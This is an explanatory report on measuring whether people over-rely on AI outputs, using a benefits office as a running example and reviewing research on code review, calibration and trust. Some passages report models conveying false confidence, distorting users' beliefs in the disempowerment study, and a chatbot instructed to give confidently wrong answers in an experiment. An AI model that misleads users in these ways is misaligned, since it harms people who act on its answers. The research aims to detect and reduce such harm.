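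The first trend looks like growing trust, as Anthropic describes it. But Anthropic adds that manual approval is the default setting, so part of the change may be users adjusting the product to their preferences (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, reposted by The Greek Courier, 2026). The people who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the tool enough to keep using it.

Experienced users may interrupt more because they watch the whole task and step in when something goes wrong, instead of approving every action, which would be a sensible change in how they supervise. They may also be setting harder tasks, or interrupting to add a detail they forgot. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the increase, saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often. We can't tell whether supervision got better or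 worse without knowing how many interruptions stopped an error.

### Editing and review comments

When a caseworker leaves an AI's answer unedited, they may not have read it, or it may have needed no changes. The amount of editing is also a poor measure of reliance. A caseworker can reverse an answer by changing "over the limit" to "under the limit", or rewrite a whole letter in a friendlier tone and leave the wrong limit in it. The office should count edits that change the decision, an amount or a date separately from edits to the style.

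Review comments on code have similar problems. Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can discuss and send back before merging it into the main code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Colleagues reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests without traceable AI use, and the rate for those with traceable use was typically about 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, AI-assisted changes were receiving 36 per cent as many human comments per thousand lines as in early 2024.

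Overtrust could explain that fall, but comments on the other changes fell almost as far, to 46 per cent of the earlier level. Trust in AI-written code cannot easily explain why people commented less on code that showed no sign of AI. They may have had less time, or automated reviewers may have picked up the small faults first. Some of the code that showed no sign of AI may also have been AI-written.

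Some evidence points the other way. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds may reflect greater care or worse code. The two findings are compatible, because a count of rounds covers only changes that somebody reviewed. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) report in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-generated pull requests in their dataset received no review. AI agents usually dominated the reviews that did take place, and people's comments were often instructions to the agent. Anyone using comments as evidence of human oversight should therefore exclude automated ones and report how many changes nobody reviewed.

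### Time to decision

The time a caseworker takes to accept an answer is an ambiguous measure of reliance. If she accepts it after four seconds, she can hardly have checked it, but she may have already known the answer and only wanted to confirm it. A long delay may mean that she checked the answer or that she was talking to the client.

*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source software, found that pull requests people made with AI closed faster than those made by people alone or AI alone, and that most closed without explicit review. Among these AI-assisted pull requests, those from developers with little or no ownership of the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. This may mean that newcomers' work, which would normally need more checking, is getting too little, or it may mean that newcomers were given small, simple tasks. The study recommends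 investigating how the tasks differ.

Waiting time can also rise without anyone taking more care. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), by He and colleagues, studies a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. AI-written code changes waited longer for review than other changes by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size. The number of changes per reviewer had roughly doubled, so a queue plausibly explains at least some of the delay. To use time as evidence of checking, an operator has to measure how long the reviewer had the output open and compare similar tasks done by the same person.

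### Opening sources

Opening the source is closer to checking an output than spending time on it or editing it. *Measuring What Matters* (Nkoom, 2026), a proposal for evaluating AI-assisted home search, calls a high acceptance rate combined with few opened explanations the most reliable quantitative sign of a trust problem, but it has no data to support that ranking. A buyer may also skip the explanation because they have already visited the street.

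The benefits office can test the signal on its own audited answers. Suppose that four months of audits have found 128 wrong answers, and the log shows whether the caseworker opened a source before deciding:

| | Wrong answers | Overridden | Over-reliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source opened | 32 | 16 | 50% |
| No source opened | 96 | 4 | 96% |

Here, caseworkers who open the source catch more errors, so the office has good reason to track whether they open it. But requiring everyone to open the source would not necessarily bring the over-reliance rate down to 50 per cent. Caseworkers may open sources mainly when they already suspect an error, and those who click only to satisfy a rule may catch nothing. The 50 per cent rate is also worrying, because it means that caseworkers accepted half of the wrong answers even when they had the evidence on screen.

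### Later reversals

If someone later reverses a decision that a user based on an AI output, the user may have accepted an error. This measure is attractive because it draws on what happened afterwards, not on how attentive the user seemed. But the decision may have been reversed because the facts, such as a family's income, or the rules had changed. Someone has to check whether the original decision was wrong given the facts and rules at the time.

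A chart of reversals by month of decision also tends to fall in the most recent months, because staff have had less time to find those errors. Comparing the share of decisions reversed within, say, 90 days of being made avoids this.

A low reversal rate that stays low is the hardest case to judge, because it can mean either that the outputs are good or that nobody is checking them. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes grew to about 90 per cent of all pull requests and the total volume tripled, yet the rates at which changes were merged and later reverted (undone) stayed about the same. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4 while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.8, so the share reverted, if anything, fell.

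This is evidence against a collapse in quality, since a lot of badly broken code would have been hard to leave in place. It is weaker evidence that reviewers were relying on the code appropriately. The company had begun to send changes through AI review and automatic approval, and *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* points out that a steady merge rate is little evidence of quality once review has become more lenient or automated. Reverts have a similar weakness, because someone has to notice a fault before undoing the change, and developers often repair faulty code with a new change instead. To find out whether reviewers' reliance was appropriate, the company would need experts to examine a random sample of merged changes that nobody has reverted.

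## Finding out what users believe and intend

On 6 October the caseworker accepted the wrong income limit after 160 seconds without opening a source. The log does not record whether she was sure of the answer or doubted it but had a client waiting on the phone. If she was sure, she needs to learn where the assistant goes wrong, but if she had doubts, she needs a quicker way to check. To find out, the office can ask caseworkers what they think or look for signs of certainty or doubt in what they type.

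### General trust scales

Researchers usually ask about trust with a questionnaire on the system as a whole. The Trust in AI Scale has 30 items in six groups and covers qualities such as ability, integrity and transparency. The Trust Of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) has about ten items and gives separate scores for how well users think they understand the system and how well they think it performs. Separate scores are useful to the benefits office because caseworkers who rate the assistant's performance highly but their own understanding poorly may not know that it can quote an old edition of the manual. A high understanding score doesn't prove that caseworkers understand the assistant, since TOAST measures only how well they think they do.

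In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) used both questionnaires in an experiment with 418 people in the UK. Participants looked at 15 AI verdicts on whether a skin lesion was melanoma, a skin cancer. They rated each verdict from 0 to 100 for trust, trustworthiness and likely accuracy. The researchers had prepared five sets of cases, which differed in the quality of the AI's verdicts.

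The set of cases that people saw explained 6.4 per cent of the variation in their trust in individual verdicts, but only 0.2 per cent of the variation in their scores on the Trust in AI Scale. Questions about single verdicts were therefore more sensitive to the cases than the general scale was, although most of the variation had other causes. For example, people's general tendency to trust AI predicted their scores on the scale.

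Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that people's judgments became better calibrated over the 15 cases. But they did not tell participants which verdicts were right, so participants had little to learn from. Caseworkers also don't find out whether a verdict was right when a family they turn away never applies.

The three ratings of each verdict were also nearly interchangeable, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93, so an operator can save users' time by asking for only one. The best choice is the rating of how likely the answer is to be right, because an audit can test it.

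### Why a trust score needs an accuracy figure

Suppose caseworkers give the assistant an average of 4.2 out of 5 on a trust scale. That could be too low if the assistant is right 99 per cent of the time, and far too high if it is right 70 per cent. The score can't be converted into a percentage, because a caseworker can strongly agree that a system has integrity without expecting a particular share of its answers to be right.

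Asking for a percentage solves that problem, but the average can still mislead. The office's audit found that 92 per cent of answers were right. If caseworkers' average confidence is also 92 per cent, they look perfectly calibrated, but the figures by type of question could be these:

| | Answers | Average confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 6,000 | 92% | 96% |
| Questions about exceptions | 4,000 | 92% | 86% |
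| All | 10,000 | 92% | 92% |

Caseworkers trust the assistant slightly too little on simple questions and too much on exceptions, which account for 560 of the 800 wrong answers. A campaign to raise or lower their overall trust would make it more accurate for one type of question and less accurate for the other.

### Four questions about one answer

To get figures like these, the office has to ask about particular answers. It could show this prompt:

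| Question | Choices |
|---|---|
| How likely is it that this answer is right? | 0 to 100 per cent |
| Did you check it? (Choose all that apply.) | No; against what I already know; in the assistant's sources; in the manual or with a colleague |
| What will you do with it? | Use it as it is; change it; not use it; not decided yet |
| What did you want from the assistant? | An answer I didn't have; confirmation of one I had; wording for a letter or note; something else |

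The second question covers checks that leave no trace in the log. Staff can compare answers to the third question with the case file. The fourth helps explain very quick decisions in the log. Benk and Sokol point out that handing a question to an AI system is itself a decision, and that researchers tend to overlook this decision when they study only whether people accept the output. Where no answer counts as correct, the office should replace the first question with something like "Did it cover what matters to this client?"

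A prompt shown with the answer records what the caseworker believes before anything else can change her mind, but asking whether she checked the answer may lead her to check it. A prompt shown after she saves her decision can't affect that decision, but she may remember being surer than she was. A prompt shown the following week would mostly test her memory.

The office could normally ask after the decision, changing the third question to "What did you do with it?", and ask earlier in a small random share of cases. If caseworkers override more answers when the prompt comes early, the early prompt is changing their behaviour. The prompt is best shown rarely, because even when it comes late, people who expect to be asked about checking may start to check more.

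Prompting caseworkers about one in every 50 answers, chosen at random, would mean 200 prompts a week. At 20 seconds each, the prompts would take just over an hour of caseworkers' time in total. If caseworkers reply to half of them and the assistant is wrong 8 per cent of the time, the office can expect about eight replies a week about wrong answers. Collecting 100 such replies would take roughly three months, and experts would have to audit the answers to find out which were wrong.

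Each prompt should have a "not now" button, because caseworkers may be on the phone. If they skip more prompts about exceptions than about simple questions, the office can weight the replies by type of question, as it did with the incomplete records, but this can't correct for caseworkers who skip prompts because they are unsure.

Long surveys have worse problems. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI had affected their work (METR, 2026). Only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed responded, and it paid about 70 per cent of the participants an average of $200 each. Many participants still reported survey fatigue, and METR would first improve the survey by shortening it. With a four-question prompt, signs of fatigue would include a falling reply rate and caseworkers giving the same four answers every time within a couple of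 seconds.

### When users are wrong about the effect of AI

A caseworker can say how confident she is, but she will find it much harder to judge how her work would have gone without the assistant. METR showed this in a trial between February and June 2025, in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 of their own tasks. The researchers randomly chose the tasks on which the developers could use AI. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) estimate that tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent).

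According to METR, the developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. This means they thought it had saved them roughly 20 per cent when it had actually slowed them down. A manager who relied on their opinion would have wrongly concluded that AI was saving time.

The slowdown estimate is out of date. In August 2025 METR began a second experiment, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and the new ones 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals include zero, but METR thinks it likely that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier.

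METR considers the new estimates unreliable, and probably too low, because some developers and tasks were missing from the study. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of those who did take part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. A benefits office would have the same problem if it asked for volunteers to work without the assistant for a week.

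Nobody knows how large the perception gap is now. The only study METR knows of that measured both the perceived and the actual effect for the same people is its own trial from early 2025. Its 2026 survey gives reasons for caution. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the medians for the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times as high, depending on the question. METR worded two of the value questions so that the answers should roughly match, but they did not.

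METR also looked closely at the seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Checking each person's answers for consistency would not reliably catch overstatement, because someone can be consistently wrong. The office should therefore measure time and accuracy directly, and use surveys to learn what caseworkers believe and why.

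### How Clio analyses conversations

Reading what people type takes up none of their time and covers people who never answer surveys, but conversations are full of private details. Anthropic built Clio to find patterns in them without analysts having to read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe five steps:

1. An AI model notes the topic of each conversation and other characteristics, while a program counts simple ones such as the number of turns.
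2. Clio converts the topic descriptions into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar, and groups neighbouring ones into clusters.
3. A model reads examples from each cluster and writes a title and summary.
4. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from broad categories such as writing assistance to narrow ones.
5. Analysts browse the clusters and can compare them by other characteristics, such as language.

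Clio has four privacy safeguards. The model leaves private information out of its notes on each conversation and out of the cluster summaries. Clio drops clusters that come from too few conversations or accounts; *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example. A model then removes any cluster whose summary still contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the clusters from a test on 5,000 conversations, but they offer no formal guarantee. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it omits the last two safeguards and can trace results to individual accounts.

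In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94 per cent to the right category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can identify what people talk about, but little evidence that it can identify why they ask, because the same words can serve different purposes. "Is the limit for a family of four $3,380?" could come from a caseworker who is about to turn a family away, or from one who has the manual open and is testing the assistant. Clio would put both questions in the same cluster, and even a more capable model couldn't reliably separate them, because their wording is identical.

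Clio also can't show what people do after a conversation, and it is unsuited to rare events. If the office set the minimum at 50 conversations and only 12 were about a particular exception, those 12 would disappear from the results or become part of a broader cluster.

### Signs of checking and of false belief

Conversations can still contain evidence of what users think. For its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) used its privacy-preserving tool to look for signs of skilled use in 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. It started with a list of 24 behaviours, but only 11 of them can be observed in a chat.

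In 85.7 per cent of the conversations, users built on earlier answers to refine their work. That share was bound to be high, because Anthropic included only conversations with several exchanges. These users were 5.6 times as likely as the others to question Claude's reasoning and four times as likely to point out missing context. Refining an answer may encourage people to examine it, but a longer conversation also gives them more chances to show that they are examining it.

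People seemed to check less when Claude produced something finished, such as a document or code, which happened in 12.3 per cent of conversations. They were more likely to state their goal clearly (by 14.7 percentage points), but less likely to identify missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (3.7) or question the reasoning (3.1). Polished work may have discouraged checking. Anthropic also suggests that facts may matter less in some of these tasks, or that people test the result elsewhere, for example by running the code.

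*Who's in Charge?* looks for a more serious problem, disempowerment, in which a user ends up with false beliefs, makes value judgments that are not really their own or acts against their values. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from a week in December 2025. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the potential for disempowerment in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The ratings cover only potential because a transcript seldom shows what a user truly values or does next.

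Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it appeared in 0.048 per cent. Rates varied widely by subject, so an average over all conversations would hide the area of greatest concern. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

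Sharma and colleagues regard their figures for actual harm as lower bounds, because people who adopt a false belief rarely announce it. Most of the users they identified still held the belief. However, false alarms could make the estimates too high. If the model wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, that would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076 per cent. The validation doesn't rule this out. Over 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but a model that always answered "mild" would also be within one level of every rating except "severe".

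Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe cases became more common in conversations that users submitted as feedback. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. Users may have come to trust AI more, or different kinds of people may have started to send feedback.

### Comparing complaints within user groups

A change in the mix of users can also distort complaint rates. As described earlier, Potts and Sudhof found in *A paradox of AI fluency* that skilled users' failures were visible far more often than novices'. This is partly because skilled users tend to work with the AI step by step, refining their goals and assessing its output. Users did this in 93 per cent of the most fluent conversations and under 1 per cent of the least fluent. The most fluent users also had more complex tasks, averaging 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.5 for the least fluent.

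Potts and Sudhof found that although skilled users had more failures, greater fluency went with more success after allowing for task complexity and conversation length. The most fluent conversations were also the most strongly associated with partial recovery from a failure, and they were associated with going round in circles too. The recovery finding is about which labels occur together more often than expected, so we can't infer from it what share of failures skilled users recover from.

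Axios' *Behind the Curtain — America's next class war* (2026) reports that experienced users got better results in Anthropic's study of over a million Claude conversations. Some of the difference could arise because people who get poor results stop using Claude.

For the benefits office, this means that complaint rates are comparable only within groups of similar users. Suppose many experienced caseworkers leave between October and January, and new ones replace them:

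| | Experienced | New | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in an October week | 7,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Reports | 21 | 3 | 24 |
| Reports per 1,000 answers | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Answers in a January week | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Reports | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Reports per 1,000 answers | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The rate of reports rose in both groups, even though the total fell by a sixth. With so few reports, the rises could be due to chance, so the office should combine several weeks of data before acting on them. It also can't conclude from the October figures that new caseworkers got better answers. If 8 per cent of answers were wrong in both groups, experienced staff reported 21 of 560 errors and new staff only 3 of 240. Auditing a random sample from each group would show whether the error rates are the same.

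The office should define the groups by something it knows independently of the conversations, such as the date when someone started using the assistant. If a model judged skill from the conversations, the grouping would be partly circular, as in Potts and Sudhof's study. Such ratings also describe conversations rather than people, and the same person may be careful in one conversation and passive in the next. Knowledge of benefits rules needs a separate category, because someone with 20 years of casework experience may be new to AI.

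Researchers first have to remove automated traffic. Potts and Sudhof found 1,654 conversations in their sample that appeared to come from someone running an online agent in a gaming chat group. The model had rated 64 per cent of them at the lowest level of fluency. Potts and Sudhof excluded these from their main comparisons, along with 4,335 conversations based on a single popular image-generation prompt.

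### Checks made outside the chat

When a caseworker reads an answer and then looks up the right limit in the printed manual, the conversation contains no record of that check. An analyst who sees only the chat would conclude that she accepted the answer without question. The same is true when someone asks a colleague or compares the answer with what she already knows.

The office can use the four-question prompt to ask about such checks, but the replies show only what people say they did. The office can compare the replies with its audits. Suppose that, over several months, caseworkers say they checked 40 answers that the audits found to be wrong, using the manual or asking a colleague. If they overrode 30 of them, the checks were probably real and useful. If they overrode only 4, they either didn't check or checked in a way that didn't work, such as using an old edition of the manual. To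 find out which, someone could sit with a few caseworkers for an afternoon, although people may check more carefully when someone is watching.

Neither method can reveal a mistake that the user doesn't know she is making. On 6 October the caseworker could truthfully have replied that the answer was 95 per cent likely to be right and that she had checked it against what she already knew. She may have correctly remembered the limit of $3,380, which applied until the end of September.

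## Tracking where uncertainty is lost

The assistant's answer on 6 October gave no sign of doubt. Answers to harder questions often do, but the sign is lost before anyone acts on them. Suppose a caseworker asks whether a lodger's rent counts towards a family's income, and the model's probability for its answer is only 55 per cent. A supervisor who opens the case file six months later finds "Lodger's rent counts as income", with no hint of the doubt.

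The doubt can get lost at any of five stages:

| Stage | What happened with the lodger | Measure over many answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own uncertainty | The probability was 55% | Calibration error |
| Wording | The answer said "This would usually count as income" | Share right among answers with a caveat, compared with the rest |
| Interface | The advice to ask a supervisor was in a closed panel | Share of caveats that users can see without clicking |
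| User's belief | The caseworker thought the answer was 90% likely to be right | Users' mean estimate minus the share right |
| Record | The note left out "usually" | Share of caveats that survive into the record |

A caveat is any wording that tells the reader this particular answer may be wrong or needs checking. A notice under every answer saying that AI can make mistakes does not count, because it doesn't separate doubtful answers from the others.

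Suppose the office applies these measures to 1,000 of its most difficult questions. The model's mean confidence is 72 per cent, and 70 per cent of its answers are right. Caseworkers put the chance that an answer is right at 88 per cent on average, which is 18 percentage points too high. The model's own overconfidence accounts for only 2 of those points, and the other 16 arise between the model's confidence and the caseworkers' estimates.

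### Calibration error

Averages can hide errors that cancel out. Calibration error, which researchers usually call expected calibration error or ECE, avoids this by comparing confidence with accuracy in separate groups. The office sorts the answers into groups by the model's confidence, finds the gap between mean confidence and the share right in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

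calibration error = sum over all groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |mean confidence − share right|

The vertical bars mean that a gap counts as positive whether confidence is too high or too low. The office's 1,000 answers could look like this:

| Model's confidence | Answers | Share right | Model's mean confidence | Caseworkers' mean estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 300 | 60% | 50% | 85% |
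| Medium | 400 | 70% | 75% | 88% |
| High | 300 | 80% | 90% | 91% |
| All | 1,000 | 70% | 72% | 88% |

0.3 × |50 − 60| + 0.4 × |75 − 70| + 0.3 × |90 − 80| = 8 percentage points

The calibration error is four times the difference between the two averages, because the model is underconfident in the first group and overconfident in the others. The last column is more worrying, because caseworkers overestimate the accuracy of answers by 11 points in the high group and by 25 in the low group. Their error is largest where knowing the model's uncertainty would have helped them most.

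Even perfectly calibrated confidence may not show which answers are wrong, so the office also needs a measure of discrimination. A common measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 50 per cent for guessing and 100 per cent for perfect discrimination.

The office can get a confidence figure by reading the probabilities the model assigns to its words, if the provider supplies them. It can also ask the model the same question ten times and count how often the answers agree, or ask it to state its confidence as a percentage. These methods don't measure quite the same thing, so the office should choose one and keep to it. None of them would have caught the error on 6 October, because the model's source was September's table and it would probably have given the old limit all ten times.

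Recent models vary a great deal in calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measured calibration errors of 6.7 percentage points for the standard version of GPT-5, 6.9 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 34.4 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right most often, in 83 per cent of cases, but was slightly less well calibrated than Opus 4.6. A human tester had the lowest calibration error of all. These models already have successors, so the office should test the model it uses, and test again if it switches to a cheaper one.

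### Whether the wording matches

Suppose 300 of the 1,000 answers contain a caveat. If 195 of these are right (65 per cent), compared with 505 of the other 700 (72 per cent), the caveats are slightly informative. If the caveats had been on the 300 answers with the lowest confidence, the figures would have been 60 and 74 per cent, so the model's wording leaves out some of the information in its confidence.

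An office that wants more than two categories can score each hedging phrase by how much confidence it conveys. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes how to produce these scores. A model writes 20 sentences around each phrase, and evaluators score the confidence each sentence conveys, which yields up to 180 scores per phrase. Caseworkers should rate at least some of the phrases themselves, because "usually" may mean something more definite to them than to a general reader.

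Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared wording with the model's internal confidence instead of its accuracy. They studied models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. An AI judge scored how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1, and the researchers calculated:

match = 1 − |decisiveness − internal confidence|

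The match was only moderate, and the models still sounded decisive on questions they mostly got wrong. A small DeepSeek model solved 63 per cent of a set of olympiad mathematics problems but only 6 per cent of a set of expert-level questions, while its decisiveness fell only from 0.83 to 0.68. One estimate of its internal confidence fell even less, from 0.76 to 0.71. Much of the problem was therefore already present in the model's internal confidence, so better wording alone would not convey enough doubt.

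Cautious wording was no more reliable. Gani and colleagues compared a Llama model with a version trained on long reasoning, which hesitated and corrected itself more. The reasoning version scored 0.46 for decisiveness on graduate-level questions, compared with 0.80 for the other model, although its internal confidence was slightly higher. Prompts designed to make wording match confidence had almost no effect.

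The study covers open-weight models, most of them small. It scores the reasoning steps, but a caseworker usually reads only the final answer. Its three estimates of internal confidence also differed considerably for the same text. Even so, the study is a good reason not to assume that an instruction such as "say when you are unsure" will work.

Researchers disagree about how useful a model's internal signal of uncertainty is. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) interprets earlier studies as showing that the signal exists but isn't reflected in the confidence the model states. The DeepSeek results suggest that the signal itself can be poor. An operator can check for both problems by using the same audited answers to test the model's internal confidence, where available, and the confidence its wording expresses.

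The user's tone may also matter. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a 2025 finding that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. A benefits office should therefore include urgent and distressed questions in its sample, because a missing caveat could do the most harm in those cases.

### What reaches the screen

The interface can hide a caveat that the model wrote. If 240 of the 300 caveats appear on the screen and the other 60 are in a closed panel or below a cut-off, the share displayed is 80 per cent. The office can calculate this share by comparing the displayed text in its log with the model's output. It should count a caveat as displayed only if the caseworker could read it without clicking or scrolling.

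An interface can also hide uncertainty by displaying the wrong number. The skin-lesion tool that Ventura and colleagues tested gave each image a melanoma score and a reliability score, which was low when the image was unlike those in the training data. One image got a melanoma score of 98 out of 100 but a reliability score of 11. If the screen had shown only the melanoma score, the result would have looked almost certain.

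Displaying the right number doesn't guarantee that people will use it. Ventura and colleagues cite controlled studies in which observed accuracy often influenced people more than the system's stated accuracy or confidence. A caseworker who has seen 50 right answers in a row may take little notice of a confidence score of 60 per cent on the next one.

### The gap between the model's confidence and the user's

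Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of a model's uncertainty is lost before it reaches the user. In their main experiments, 301 people read a model's answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions, with its explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The participants could not see the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from its word probabilities.

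Some participants saw the models' standard explanations. Others saw explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and the researchers then selected the cases in which this wording matched the model's confidence. The calibration errors, in percentage points, were:

| | Model | Users, standard explanations | Users, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.4 | 26.4 | 15.0 |
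| PaLM 2 | 15.4 | 29.1 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 14.1 | 16.5 | 11.1 |

With standard explanations, users were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination was 59 to 60 per cent, compared with 75 to 78 per cent for the models' own confidence. Matched wording raised users' discrimination to between 65 and 69 per cent, so users can interpret expressions of doubt when the wording is informative. An office that finds an 18-point gap should therefore check its assistant's wording before blaming its caseworkers.

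Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. If an operator makes a change that lengthens answers, the gap between people's confidence and the answers' accuracy can widen even if accuracy stays the same.

However, matched wording did not lead to better decisions. Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and their answers were no more accurate with matched wording. Most participants lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When participants gave a different answer from the model's, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of the same questions. Caseworkers have a manual and colleagues to consult, so they could benefit more, but the experiment does not show that they would.

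The matched results may also look slightly better than they should, because Steyvers and colleagues chose the cut-offs between the three phrases to get good results on the same data, although other cut-offs gave broadly similar ones. The models are old, so it would be wrong to assume that a current assistant has gaps of the same size. But an operator can repeat the method, which needs only audited answers and a confidence question.

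### When people stop saying "I don't know"

A person who is unsure can decline to answer, and a caseworker can leave a question open or take it to a supervisor. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI advice changes how willing people are to decline. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer.

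The researchers chose questions that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. If the advice were right, a fall in "I don't know" answers would be hard to interpret, because accepting good advice is usually sensible. In Study 1a, people in the AI group could ask the live model each question. About 10 per cent of these requests failed, so the later studies used recorded answers from the same model. The recorded answers contained no expressions of doubt. One answer was that the team wears "a bright yellow uniform", when the uniform is white and red.

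| Study | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
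| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The effect on declining is large and appears in every study. Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, reports the fall from 44 to 3 per cent alongside figures for accuracy and confidence, but the three results come from different studies and don't describe one group of people.

Study 2 is the most useful for monitoring because participants also rated their confidence in each answer. Without money at stake, mean confidence was 29.6 out of 100 in the group without AI and 75.9 in the group with it. Mean confidence exceeded the percentage of correct answers by about 2 points without AI and 66 points with it.

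The same data show where the extra mistakes came from. Out of every 100 questions, people without AI got 28 right and 55 wrong and declined 17. People with AI got 10 right and 89 wrong and declined 1. Wrong answers rose by 34, and right answers fell by 18. So the AI filled in answers for people who would otherwise have declined, and it also led some people away from answers they would have got right.

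Many participants probably just copied the advice. Two of the 18 recorded answers, a green turtle and a white uniform with blue trim, were arguably acceptable under the researchers' marking scheme, so someone who copied every recorded answer would have scored up to 11 per cent on average. The AI groups without money at stake scored between 7 and 11 per cent.

When money was at stake, people earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and lost nothing by declining, so it made sense to decline whenever an answer was less than 50 per cent likely to be right. In Study 2, people with AI almost never did so. Under the payment rule, they would have lost about 38 cents each on average, compared with 7 cents for people without AI. Money had no clear effect on how often people declined in that study, perhaps because the instructions mentioned it only at the start.

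In Study 3, people saw a reminder of the payments before every question. The share of questions they declined rose from 2 to 8 per cent with AI and from 32 to 41 per cent without it. Money also made people ask for advice less often, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and give more right answers when they had access to AI. None of the three studies that tested it supported Marcoccia and colleagues' prediction that AI would weaken the effect of money on how often people declined.

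In Study 4 the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines. The share declined fell from 35 to 1 per cent without money at stake and from 39 to 7 per cent with it. Making advice optional is therefore unlikely to be much of a safeguard by itself. (One sentence in the paper says that money improved accuracy when AI was unavailable, but its tables show the reverse.)

These experiments are good evidence that a confident wrong answer from an AI can lead people to answer when they would otherwise have said "I don't know". They don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Film trivia is unlike casework, the stakes were small, and the researchers picked questions that the AI would fail. Newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, often answered these questions correctly but failed on the hardest. Nobody has tested whether advice that is usually right reduces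 "I don't know" answers to the same extent. If it does, that could be quite reasonable. The researchers also did not record whether people checked the advice elsewhere, or test whether a caveat would have helped.

The benefits office could track the share of questions that caseworkers leave open or refer to a supervisor. Suppose that share falls from 12 to 3 per cent after the office introduces the assistant. The assistant may have settled many of those questions correctly, so the office should audit a sample of the kinds of question that caseworkers used to refer.

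### "Cognitive surrender"

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people short reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, and let most of the participants consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, always with confidence.

In the first experiment, people solved 46 per cent of the puzzles without AI. With AI, they solved 71 per cent when its advice was right and 32 per cent when it was wrong. Participants consulted the chatbot on about half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93 per cent of the right answers and 80 per cent of the wrong ones. People who chose to ask may have been those with no answer of their own, so the 80 per cent figure does not estimate how often people in general would accept a wrong answer.

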